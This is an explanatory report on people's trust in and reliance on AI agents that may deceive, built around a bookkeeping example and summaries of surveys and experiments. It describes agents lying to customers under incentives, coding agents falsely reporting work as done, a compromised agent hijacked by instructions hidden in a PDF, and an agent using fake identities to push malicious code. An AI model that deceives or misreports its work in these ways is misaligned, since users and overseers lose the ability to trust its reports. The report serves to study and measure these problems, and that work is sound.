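# Working with AI agents that may deceive: how people trust them, detect deception and decide when to rely on them

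## What counts as deception by an AI agent at work

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, files or code, and then reports back to a person. A bookkeeper might ask one to load a quarter's supplier invoices into the accounts system and compare each with its purchase order. The agent works through these steps and writes a message when it stops. That message is often the only part of the work anyone reads. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action of the agents they delegate to, so the closing report often becomes their main account of what happened.

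Deception, in the broad sense, means causing someone to hold a false belief. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, treat this as the common core of the many definitions. In a stricter sense, the deceiver causes the false belief because that belief serves a goal. If an agent tells a bookkeeper that every invoice matched when eleven did not, and she believes it, the agent has deceived her in the broad sense. The message alone does not show whether it has also deceived her in the strict sense. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, here the bookkeeper's firm and, day to day, the bookkeeper herself. The target is whoever comes to hold the false belief.

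Trust is a person's attitude towards an agent, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is what the person does, such as following the agent's advice or accepting its work. A bookkeeper may give an agent a middling trust rating and still release its payments without checking them, because the books must close that night. Overreliance is accepting work that is wrong or misleading, and underreliance is redoing by hand work that was right.

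Calibration is the match between how much the bookkeeper trusts or relies on the agent and how much it deserves it. If the agent handles domestic invoices well and foreign-currency ones badly, a well-calibrated bookkeeper accepts the domestic ones without checking them and checks the rest. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) names appropriate reliance, rather than maximum acceptance, as the design goal. The time and effort that checking takes is called the verification cost. With 412 invoices, opening every one could take her more time and effort than the agent saved.

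### One false report, five explanations

Suppose the agent reports "All 412 invoices loaded and checked", but eleven of them were never compared with purchase orders. The agent could have come to write that sentence in at least five different ways.

The agent may have made a mistake. Perhaps the comparison tool skipped eleven files but still returned a success code, and the agent took the code to mean that every file had been compared. Yang and colleagues describe a coding agent that ran a code checker, kept only the line of output stating that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and reported "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error. The remedy for this kind of mistake is a better tool or a fuller reading of its output.

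A message can also mislead when it contains no error and there is no intent to deceive. Suppose the software uses "checked" for any file that opened properly. All 412 files did open, but the bookkeeper takes the word to mean more than that. Sarkadi and colleagues call such cases "banal" deception, a term from the media scholar Simone Natale. Putting people in the right context with a technology is enough for deception to happen, even if the technology has no intention of deceiving. Much of the deception comes from the reader's own inferences about what a fluent and confident sentence seems to imply.

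In the third history, the bookkeeper knows that some invoices have not been loaded and checked. Her firm is short of cash and has instructed the agent to tell suppliers that all their invoices have been, so that they stop asking about payment. Here the agent deceives people outside the firm to serve the firm's own goal.

The fourth case is the one people usually have in mind when they worry about deceptive AI. The agent's own log shows eleven missing comparisons, but it reports 412 anyway because it has learned to deliver a finished job. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training could cause this, because it may reward correct code and answers that sound complete, while honest self-reporting is harder to measure and so harder to reward.

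Last, the agent may be compromised, meaning that an outsider has tampered with it so that it misleads its own user. For example, the outsider might hide instructions in a supplier's PDF for the agent to change a bank account number and report every invoice as checked. Researchers have staged this case in experiments with human participants.

The bookkeeper reads the same six words in every history except the third. To tell the histories apart, she would need the log, the agent's instructions and the files it opened. Even these might not be enough for the fourth, since a log can show that the agent had the right figure without showing why it gave the wrong one.

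### Whom the agent deceives, and for whom

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi expected deceptive agents to become an ordinary part of commerce and office computing. He argued in *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other* and the journal article *Artificial liars* (2000) that agents would deceive for good reasons as well as malicious ones. Sarkadi and colleagues draw three relations from his work: an agent may deceive on behalf of its principal, deceive on its own initiative, or deceive its own principal or user.

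His examples are mostly benign. A database gives an unauthorised visitor a cover story to protect confidential records. A bidding agent conceals the most its owner would pay, as people do when they haggle. For the third relation, he imagines a personal assistant that slightly distorts the truth to protect its user from short-sighted preferences, much as a doctor keeps quiet about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient.

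The relations overlap in practice. The scenarios that Sarkadi and colleagues put to the public combine the first two, because the agent decides by itself to mislead and its principal benefits. A compromised agent is harder to classify, because it deceives its own principal on behalf of an outsider, who takes over the principal's role. At work, the principal and the user are often different people. If the employer configures the bookkeeper's agent to keep certain facts from her, the case is an example of the first relation for the employer and of the third for her, as the person deceived.

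For a co-worker the third relation matters most, because when the agent misleads the bookkeeper, the person who would have corrected the error is the one who believes it. She would also rely on the agent's false message to decide whether to check. When the firm misleads its suppliers, by contrast, somebody inside knows the true state of the invoices and could stop. The bookkeeper closes the month on the false record, and another agent that resumes the job next week will also depend on it, a risk Yang and colleagues point out for coding work that spans several sessions. Kind motives do not change much, since an assistant that hid eleven gaps to spare her a late night has still left her with wrong ledgers.

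### Whether deception requires intention

Philosophers and roboticists disagree about whether anything can deceive without meaning to. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) describe both sides in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* before arguing for one. Thomas Carson defines deception, roughly, as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and a definition by Zuckerman and colleagues also depends on what the deceiver intends. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper apply the same standard to Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to comfort older people. They argue that Paro involves no deception, because it can give comfort without anyone intending residents to believe it is a real seal.

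This view has much to recommend it because it separates being wrong from deceiving, and most of our sense of when to blame someone depends on that difference. Without it, even a misprint would count as deception. The distinction is also useful to managers, since a careless colleague and a lying one call for different treatment.

Sharkey and Sharkey consider deception from the perspective of the person deceived. They follow the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that lying requires intention but deception does not. Someone who is misinformed, tired or muddled can deceive a listener by passing on a falsehood in good faith. The viceroy butterfly, which birds could safely eat, deceives them without intending to because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby, try to feed it and give up their own bed for it, though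 its makers designed it as a children's toy. The argument is stronger when applied to AI agents, because people can see errors in an agent's work, such as a wrong ledger, but can't inspect its intentions with any confidence.

The price is that honest error now counts as deception. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, look for a way between, and borrow it from the study of animal signals. In their definition a signaler emits a signal *Y* at time *t*; a receiver forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if three conditions hold:

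- the action brings the signaler an actual or potential gain;
- the action is a reasonable response for someone who holds that belief;
- the belief is out of line with the signaler's own belief.

In the invoice case, *Y* is the message, *X* is the bookkeeper's belief that all 412 passed, *A* is her approval, and the gain is whatever benefit the agent's training or instructions attach to approved work. Chen and colleagues look for signs of strategy to exclude hallucinations, which are fabrications that models produce because they lack the right information. The false signal should become more likely as the gain from it grows, it should recur in similar circumstances, and changing it in an experiment should change the receiver's belief and action. They use much the same test to distinguish deception from what Hicks and colleagues call "bullshit", which is output produced without regard for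 the truth, where any gain is accidental.

This definition does not fully avoid claims about the agent's mind, as it was meant to. Its third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, so somebody still has to say what the agent believes. What counts as a gain for software is also debatable. But investigators can test for signs of strategy by holding the facts fixed, changing how much the agent would gain from a false statement, and seeing whether false statements become more common. This test requires no opinion about machine minds, and it is probably the most usable way to interpret "because it serves a goal" in a workplace.

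### How often agents mislead

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment close to that design. Its benchmark, KnownLieBench, has a language model act as a customer-service agent in eight fields, including airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. In every scored case, a written rule plainly favours the customer, and before the conversation starts the model has correctly answered a neutral question about what the rule gives that customer. A later false denial therefore cannot come from ignorance of the rule.

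The agent then talks to the customer under one of three prompts. The first gives it a business incentive to deny the claim and never mentions lying, the second orders it to deny the claim and invent an explanation, and the third is an honest control. A second model judges the transcript and counts a lie only if it can quote the agent's exact words.

Across 18 models, agents with only the incentive lied in about 24 to 25% of cases on average, while agents under instruction lied in about 69%. Rates varied very widely around these averages, as these results for customers with a medium level of starting trust show.

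| Model | Lied with incentive only | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 37.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.1% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.2% | 85.9% |

MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are about equally willing to lie on command, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lies roughly seventeen times as often without being told to. A firm that tests only whether a model will obey an order to lie therefore learns little about what the model does under ordinary commercial pressure. The small percentages are uncertain because each rate of lying comes from at most 64 scored conversations, so 1.6% is a single lie. Outside debt collection, where threats and false facts were more common, the models invented a policy in 82 to 96% of the lies that the researchers classified.

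The customers in this study were AI agents, with a trust level that the designers set and a rule for updating it. Among the 11 models that lied most, simulated customers with low starting trust caught 72% of the incentive-driven lies, and those with high starting trust caught 32%. This gap largely reflects the study's design, which made low-trust customers more likely to check the policy, and it does not describe how people behave. The study also concerns outsiders, the first two of Castelfranchi's relations. An agent that cheats a customer for the company does not necessarily mislead the employee who supervises it. Agents have also tried to deceive real people. In a July 2026 test at the UK AI Security Institute, the subject of AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent used fake identities to press an open-source project's maintainer to approve malicious code. The maintainer caught the attempt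 and refused, according to the institute's statement in the legal news service Out-Law.

The best evidence on agents that mislead their own users comes from programming, where tools log the work as it happens. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by declaring success too early. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message, but a growing share of their objections concerned false reporting. In the minority of episodes where the log shows a resolution, 91.49% required explicit pushback from the developer, and 2.99% ended with the agent correcting itself unprompted.

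Counting objections misses every false report that nobody caught. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 435 work reports at random and comparing each with the agent's own records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. The two studies share a data source, so they are not independent, and both use logs that developers chose to make public. Still, the 37.24% figure is the closest available answer to the bookkeeper's question of how often "done" is not quite true.

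Yang and colleagues also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after being challenged, and classed 69.3% as overstated success. Some of these agents had done real work. One merged the required changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository, so its user was still waiting for the change. Another reported that a repair to a database would create the missing tables. The user noticed that something was wrong after restarting the server and seeing the same errors, but could identify the problem only after complaining, when the agent found that its routine was discarding every instruction it was supposed to run. Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the median time was under six minutes.

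None of this shows that the agents were deceiving anyone in the strict sense. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the records fail to support it, whatever the cause, and Tang and colleagues could not infer a cause from the log in almost half of the misreporting episodes. However, the direction of the errors is suggestive. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, reviewers compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. One agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported that two test tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its log showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions it had recorded for the version it delivered.

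If these were careless mistakes, some agents should also have reported failure after succeeding. Nine reports are too few to rule out chance or overconfidence, but the pattern is what we would expect if agents were rewarded more for claiming success than for admitting failure. It also suggests a rough rule that the bookkeeper can check a report of eleven missing invoices less closely than a report that all 412 are done.

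## Asking people what deception by agents they accept

How much people mind being misled by agents is a separate question from how often it happens. A firm that lets an agent stall its suppliers, for example, may want to know how customers and staff would judge it. Researchers usually study such judgments by having people read a short story, or vignette, in which one party deceives another, and rate what happens. They can change one detail between versions, such as whether the deceiver is a person or a machine, and compare the ratings to see how much that detail matters.

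In 2023 the deceptive agents in such stories were mostly imaginary, but they no longer are. The agents in *Trilemma* (2026) acted for a person while trying to keep her secrets, and some made false claims. Adding an instruction never to lie on her behalf did not lower the rate of false claims.

### The same trick by a person or a machine

Sarkadi and colleagues tested whether people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same deception at work. They wrote stories about five jobs: a secretary working for a manager, a marketing expert working for a company, a lawyer working for a client, a spokesperson for a big pharmaceutical company and a spokesperson for a government. The deceiver was either a human or an AI. The participant gained from the deception, was its target, or stood by while the deceiver misled one stranger to benefit another. The researchers randomly assigned each participant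 to one of these six combinations and showed them all five stories in that version.

In the marketing story, a business owns a machine that never gives false information but is good at misleading advertisements. The machine detects that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and uses this mistake to make the business's offer look better than a competitor's. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how permissible the machine's behaviour and the use of its services were, how likely they were to trust it in general, and how willing they would be to buy its services if they could afford them. They then imagined that the deception had been discovered and rated how responsible each party was.

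The researchers recruited 810 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 424 who finished and passed the attention checks. These participants were 33 years old on average and described themselves as somewhat religious and somewhat conservative. The researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting data, so they could not choose their hypotheses to fit the results.

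Whether the deceiver was human or AI made almost no difference. The AI scored 0.02 points higher on permissibility, 0.01 lower on trust and 0.03 higher on willingness to buy. The standard errors were around 0.2, so the true difference could be up to about 0.4 points in either direction. The participant's role in the story had no detectable effect either. People who imagined being the target trusted the deceiver 0.35 points less than bystanders, which is within the margin of error.

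Sarkadi and colleagues think participants judged the deceivers leniently because they were doing their jobs. People expect a marketing expert to promote the business, and each deceiver acted in its user's interest. Participants may have judged whether the agent carried out its duties honestly rather than whether its audience ended up with true beliefs. The marketing trick also relies on the customer's own bad arithmetic, a passive kind of deception that, on one philosophical reading, even Kant would have allowed. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them. A test would need a version in which the deceiver goes beyond what the job requires.

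### What the missing difference can support

Every participant read about a deceiver, and no version had an honest human or machine for comparison, so these data can't show how much the deception lowered trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would rate their trust in an honest human marketer at 8 out of 10 and in an honest marketing machine at 6, and that both ratings would fall to 5 if the marketers misled customers. The two deceivers would tie, as they did in the study, even though trust fell three points for the human and only one for the machine. The study supports the claim that people rated deceptive machines about the same as deceptive humans in these five jobs, but not the claim that deception does little harm to trust in AI.

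The ratings are also oddly high. The regression coefficients and sample averages together imply a mean of roughly 7 out of 10 on every measure, including trust in a known deceiver and blame for the deception. Participants who rated themselves as more religious gave higher ratings throughout. Each extra point of religiosity went with 0.21 more points of permissibility, 0.37 more of trust and 0.37 more of blame for the beneficiary. A simpler explanation than considered moral judgement is that some people favour the high end of any scale, including the one for religiosity, although someone could consistently think that a lawyer's bluff is acceptable and that the client is fully responsible for it. If many participants favoured high ratings in this way, changing a human into a machine would have been unlikely to move their answers. This habit can't explain every result, though, because people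 who placed themselves higher on the social ladder gave higher ratings for permissibility and trust without clearly assigning more blame.

The study's regression table is safer to cite than its text. The study reports that politically conservative people trusted deceivers more, but the coefficient for political view is −0.04 with a standard error of 0.06, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The only outcome conservatism predicted was more blame for the deceiver.

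Sarkadi and colleagues warn that their sample does not represent the United States, let alone other cultures, and that they varied only a few factors. Their stories also leave out large-scale malicious deception. They want later work to separate the effects of the individual stories. This matters because their regressions use one observation per participant, which combines responses to stories as different as a secretary's fib and a government's spin into a single score.

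Another gap for anyone who works alongside an agent is that even when the participant is the target, the deceiver works for somebody else. None of the versions has an agent telling its own user that a job is finished when it isn't, which is the bookkeeper's problem with her eleven unchecked invoices.

### How much the story matters

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) suggests what that single score might hide. Its 498 participants each read one of three stories about robots. In one, a robot tells an elderly woman that her dead husband is still alive. In another, a shop robot expresses pain while moving a heavy object with a human colleague. In the third, a housekeeping robot secretly records guests in a rental home.

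| Story | Mean approval (−100 to +100) | Mean deceptiveness (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about Maria's husband | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| Robot co-worker showing pain | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| Secret recording | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People found the lie to Maria and the show of pain about equally deceptive, yet their approval of the two differed by 62 points. When asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour, many people defended the lie as a way to prevent harm or spare Maria's feelings. Only ten called the lie unjustifiable, compared with 58 for the recording. Approval of the lie still varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points.

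Approval of the best-liked and worst-liked robot stories differed by nearly half the length of the scale. In the study by Sarkadi and colleagues, swapping a human for a machine moved ratings by at most about 4% of that study's scale. The comparison is rough because the two samples answered different questions, but an employer would probably learn more from asking what the agent conceals, and from whom, than from asking whether people mind that it is a machine. The setting, motive and target all change together in the robot stories, so we can't tell which matters most. The stories also have no human deceivers, so we don't know whether people would have forgiven a nurse for the same lie.

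Stories let researchers collect many opinions cheaply and control exactly what each person reads. In Scimex's *Is it ok for robots to lie?*, Rosero, who led the robot study, described its results as a baseline for other experiments to confirm or dispute. Rosero expected live or simulated encounters to reveal more about how people perceive these robots. A story also tells readers about the deception, which a real target would not know about. Readers know that the housekeeping robot is recording, but the guest sees only a robot making the bed. Ratings of stories therefore measure what people would condone if they knew about it, not whether they would notice it.

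### People who had already been misled

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied remembered cases rather than imagined ones in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*. Through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, they surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and believed it had given them deceptive answers. The researchers used "deceptive" in the banal sense, which covers any false, inaccurate or misleading output. The survey took about four minutes, and they later interviewed 12 of the respondents for half an hour each.

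The most common complaint was oversimplification (118 people), followed by outdated information (104), factual inaccuracies (87), misleading implications (59) and fabricated stories (36). Half of the respondents had run into such answers while using ChatGPT for research. Few routinely checked its output, and only 8.64% said they always did. After a deceptive answer, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

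The true share of people who carry on using ChatGPT is probably lower than that last result suggests, because Zhan and colleagues recruited recent users and so missed anyone who had given up on it more than six months earlier. The sample also leaves out people whom ChatGPT had fooled completely, since they had nothing to report. The paper also finds that women and people who knew less about language models were more likely to cut back, but the *p*-values for both results (0.006) are above the threshold of 0.005 that the researchers had set to allow for multiple tests. The evidence is also getting old, as the interviews took place in January and February 2024. In the survey, 61% of respondents used ChatGPT only about once a week, to get answers rather than to hand over work.

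The interviews are more useful to survey writers, because they show how people understand the word "deception". Nine of the 12 interviewees stressed that ChatGPT does not deceive on purpose, because it has no consciousness. An engineer at a robotics company said, "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence." When such people answer a survey about deceptive AI, their answers partly reflect whether they think software can deceive at all. The stories by Sarkadi and colleagues avoid this problem by stating what the machine realises and does, but they thereby give it a clear purpose that a real user could rarely confirm.

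Some interviewees also described answers that would be hard to classify in any survey. A marketing manager asked for a list of leading thinkers in her industry and got a mix of real and invented people. A solicitor said that on unfamiliar subjects he would take ChatGPT's answer as true.

### Who gets the blame

Replacing the human with a machine in the job stories had its clearest effect on blame. Participants held the beneficiary less responsible when the deceiver was an AI, by 0.53 points out of ten (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.91). A company that misleads its customers through a machine might therefore be blamed slightly less than if a human marketer had misled them.

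Sarkadi and colleagues point out that a human marketer could have chosen another job, while the machine exists only to do this one. That would be a reason to blame the machine less, and their discussion treats it as having received less blame, but the difference for deceivers (−0.30) could easily be due to chance. It is less clear why the point would reduce blame for the beneficiary. The questionnaire itself may have lowered the ratings in the AI versions, because participants there also rated the machine's developers, who had no equivalent in the human versions. People who see three candidates for blame may assign a little less to each. A human version that included an equivalent party, such as the agency that trained the marketer, would help settle this.

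Other studies confirm that people attribute deception to humans behind the machine when they can identify any. In the story of the secret recording, only 20% of participants thought that nobody other than the robot had been deceptive, and 111 people named the owner or manager of the property. For the other two robots, more than three-quarters of participants named nobody else. In the ChatGPT survey, about half of the respondents held the designers or creators responsible for misleading output, while 21% blamed ChatGPT itself and 10% blamed the users.

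Lighter blame would matter in practice if it encouraged people to delegate dishonest work to machines. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people reported the outcome of die rolls, sometimes with a machine reporting for them. Without a machine, 95% were truthful. That fell to about 75% when they wrote the rules the machine followed, and to around half when they chose the data that trained it. The experiments measured what people do through a machine, not how onlookers judge them, but the results suggest that a firm should decide who is responsible for an agent's statements before the agent starts making them.

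### Colleagues, bosses and unsupervised workers

Surveys of comfort with AI at work include far more people than the studies of deception, and managers are more likely to have seen their results. The best known is from Workday, which sells software for managing staff and AI agents. In *Research Reveals 75% of Employees Are Ready to Work with AI* (2025), three-quarters of respondents are comfortable working alongside agents, but far fewer would accept one as a manager. Workday calls the respondents "employees" and "workers", but they were 2,950 decision-makers and software implementation leaders, who are more likely to deploy an agent than to be managed by one.

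Two universities, which have no product to sell, surveyed the general public in 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* draws on telephone interviews with a random sample of American adults in March. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* draws on a larger online panel from July. The researchers weighted the panel to match the population but did not select it at random.

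| Survey | Respondents | What they accept | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workday | 2,950 decision-makers and software leaders | Working alongside AI agents | 75% |
| Workday | as above | An AI agent as manager | 30% |
| Workday | as above | Agents working in the background without human knowledge | 24% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,397 US adults | A job in which an AI program assigns tasks and sets the schedule | 15% |
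| Rutgers University | 5,154 US adults | AI assisting with hiring, without the final say | 34% |
| Rutgers University | as above | AI making the final hiring decision unsupervised | under 10% |

All three surveys show people becoming less willing as the AI gains authority. Workday's 30% is twice Quinnipiac's 15%, but the two are hard to compare because the respondents, year and question all differ, and "comfortable being managed" is vaguer than a program that sets your hours. Among employed people in the Quinnipiac poll, white-collar workers were no more willing than blue-collar workers (11% against 16%). Answers are more favourable when the question is about benefits, as in *A third of workers believe having an AI boss would make them more productive* (Cawley, 2026), but a person could expect to get more done under an AI boss and still refuse the job.

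Workday's 24% comes closest to the subject of deception, because it concerns agents that people don't know about. ITPro's *Workers view agents as ‘important teammates’* changed this to agents operating "without human supervision", but a firm can let an agent run unsupervised overnight with everyone's knowledge. Computer Weekly's *Workday research* made a bigger mistake, reporting that 30% were uncomfortable with an AI manager when 30% were comfortable. A manager who wants to rely on such a percentage should find the original question first.

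Workday also reports that 36% of respondents whose organisations were still exploring agents trusted their organisation to use them responsibly, compared with 95% of those whose organisations were further along. Workday concludes that experience builds confidence, but the causation could equally run the other way, since organisations whose leaders distrust agents are unlikely to move beyond exploring them.

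The published questions in the table measure comfort with an unspecified and presumably honest agent. None describes an agent that misleads anyone, so they offer little guidance on what staff would tolerate from a deceptive one. Stated attitudes also do not reliably predict behavior. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and employment, describes people who strongly disapprove of AI managers in principle but are more accepting in practice. In Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of employed Americans said AI now does most or all of some task that they or their team once gave to a colleague or contractor.

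### How to ask better questions

The most valuable addition to a survey about deceptive agents is an honest one. Suppose the bookkeeper's firm wants to know how a false report would affect her colleagues' trust. It could describe an agent that compares 401 invoices with their purchase orders and reports that eleven are missing, and another that does the same work but reports that all 412 are done. The difference between the two ratings is the trust that the false report costs. If the firm also wants to know whether people forgive a machine more readily than a person, it needs the same pair of stories about a human clerk, and should then compare the two losses:

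(honest agent − deceptive agent) − (honest clerk − deceptive clerk)

Sarkadi and colleagues covered only the deceptive halves of this comparison. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) offers a model for asking matched questions about people and machines. Its researchers interviewed 22 Microsoft staff about the qualities they value in colleagues and in AI tools, then ran parallel surveys about human co-workers and about AI, with 1,534 respondents.

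A question should also specify whom the agent deceives. "Would you accept an agent that withholds information?" could mean withholding it from a supplier, an auditor or the person answering, and the robot study suggests that answers might differ widely between these cases. The story should also state who gains and whether the agent followed an instruction or acted on its own. If the firm cares most about agents that mislead their own users, at least one story must include such an agent.

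Asking about concrete jobs helps because people know their own work better than they know "AI". *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked American workers about the tasks in their own occupations and found that they felt positive about automating some of them, often because it would free time for more valuable work. When the researchers asked more openly how people imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fears or other negative feelings. A firm that asked only the general question would not learn which tasks its staff would gladly hand over.

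Having people rate many cases on the same scales makes it possible to compare the ratings. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) took this approach, and one of its sets of cases covered 20 ways of treating AI systems. The five that people found least acceptable all involved deceiving or forcing the AI, so people seem to dislike deception even when the target is a machine. Including some items for which a high score means disapproval would also reveal respondents who choose 7 for everything.

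The better design needs more people. If trust ratings vary as much as they did in the job stories, a survey needs about 285 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two versions. Comparing the two losses with the same precision takes about 570 people for each of the four versions, or nearly 2,300 in all. A firm with 200 staff could instead show everyone both the honest and the deceptive report and compare each person's two answers. This needs far fewer people but makes the purpose of the survey obvious. Varying the order of the reports and analysing the first answers separately would give some idea of how much this affects their answers.

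## Measuring trust, reliance and detection separately

Trust, reliance and detection each need their own measure, because someone can be high on one and low on the others. The bookkeeper's firm might learn from a good survey that its staff rate their trust in the agent at 6 out of 10. It still wouldn't know whether they check the agent's reports before paying suppliers, or whether they could tell a false report from a true one if they looked.

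### Why trust ratings are a poor guide to behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Many researchers still use this definition. Lee and See argue that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, and trust shapes an intention to rely on the agent, but circumstances often prevent people from acting on that intention. For example, an operator who trusts a machine may have no time to switch it on, or may find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

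A single rating also combines different reasons for trust. Lee and See distinguish how well the automation performs, how it works and what it is for. The last includes whether it has a motive to lie. The bookkeeper could think her agent is very competent and still doubt that it reports its failures.

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collected 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how much they used automation or went along with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but both extremes came from experiments with fewer than 20 people. The true relationship may be stronger than the average, because noisy ratings weaken correlations.

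Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that when experiments made automation more reliable, people's trust ratings rose twice as fast as their dependence on it. A firm that upgrades its agent and tracks only trust ratings would probably overestimate how much more its staff rely on it.

People can trust one source more but rely more on another. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI. The paper attributes this to social factors, on which the AI scored higher than the experts.

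### Twenty professionals and one hidden flaw

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) measured trust, behaviour and results for the same realistic task. They recruited 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from data science, design, product management and software engineering. Participants first answered questions about their data-science expertise, their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. The participants then had 30 minutes to do a data-science task that a major US software company had used in hiring. All of them used the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

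The task is to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The dataset has no record of who has left, and the agent is told this in its instructions. Given only those instructions, the agent makes up a "left the company" label from some of the columns, then predicts that label from the same columns. The notebook looks finished, but its accuracy of 90% or more is meaningless and misleads anyone who believes it, because the model is only recovering a rule that the agent invented.

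People who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their output at the end (a rank correlation of 0.68) and more satisfied with using AI (0.53), but their notebooks did not get clearly better grades for completeness or validity. With only 17 notebooks graded for validity, a correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderate link in either direction.

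People's accounts of how they delegate were a poor guide to what they did. Participants rated how involved they usually stay when working with an agent on a five-level scale, and two researchers later rated each session on the same scale. The 12 participants with less expertise were on average 1.08 levels less involved than they had said. Seven of them had overstated their involvement and none had understated it, while the eight experts were about right on average. Part of this gap may exist because the question asked about usual work, not an unfamiliar task. Greater observed involvement correlated with a better understanding of the finished work (0.73) and a less complete notebook (−0.59).

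Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of them had models that contained the circular label, and none of the 11 noticed, although four were experts. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were expert data scientists.

Ma and colleagues sensibly present these findings as hypotheses for larger studies. Trust and expertise rose together in the sample (a correlation of 0.51) and only one expert had low trust, so the study can't cleanly separate their effects. Still, their employer could have learned from a trust survey how these 20 people would feel about the work, but very little about whether it was sound.

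### Counting reliance

To measure reliance, a researcher needs to know whether each recommendation was right or misleading and whether the person followed it. Each decision then has one of four outcomes: the person follows or rejects a right recommendation, or follows or rejects a misleading one.

| | Person follows it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
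| **Advice is wrong or misleading** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations about whether to pay invoices, of which 80 are sound and 20 are misleading. A clerk follows 72 of the sound ones and 14 of the misleading ones. She rejected 8 of the 80 sound recommendations, so her underreliance is 10%. She followed 14 of the 20 misleading ones, so her overreliance is 70%. Dividing the 14 by all 100 recommendations would instead give 14%, which is low mostly because few of the recommendations were misleading.

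Many studies use cruder measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. The example of a second clerk, Ben, shows what these measures can miss.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
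| Sound recommendations followed (of 80) | 72 | 60 |
| Misleading recommendations followed (of 20) | 14 | 2 |
| Agreement with the agent | 86% | 62% |
| Right decisions | 78% | 78% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 25% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 10% |

Ana and Ben are equally accurate, and both would have done slightly better by following every recommendation, which gives 80% accuracy. But Ana pays 14 invoices she should have stopped, while Ben pays two and holds up 20 good ones. Ben's mistakes cost the firm less if following a misleading recommendation costs more than rejecting a sound one, as it usually does in accounts payable.

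The four cells also can't show whether the agent changed anyone's mind. Ana may have followed some of the misleading advice because she would have made the same mistake herself. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people therefore give their own answer first, then see the advice and can change their answer. Suppose Ana's first answer was right for 12 of the 20 misleading recommendations, and she kept it six times. Her *relative self-reliance*, the share of correct first answers she kept after seeing misleading advice, is 50%. The advice led her to abandon six right answers, but she had made the other eight mistakes before seeing it. The matching measure for sound advice, *relative AI reliance*, is the share of wrong first answers that she corrects after seeing the advice.

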